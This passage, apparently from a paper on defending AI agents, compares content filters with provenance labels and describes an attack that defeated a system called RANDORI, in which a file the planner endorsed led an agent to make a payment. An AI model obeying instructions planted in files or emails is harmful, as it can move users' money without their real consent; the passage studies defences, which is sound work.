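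Syed and colleagues warn against directly comparing results from defences that act at different layers. A filter checks what a text says, while a label records where it came from. The guest's polite request for a price list would probably pass a filter because it doesn't look like an attack, but its label would stop the email.

A filter may work better than a provenance label once a user or planner has decided to trust a source. In the attack that defeated RANDORI, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment the file specified. After the planner endorsed the file, the label no longer helped, and only a check of the payment itself could have revealed the problem.
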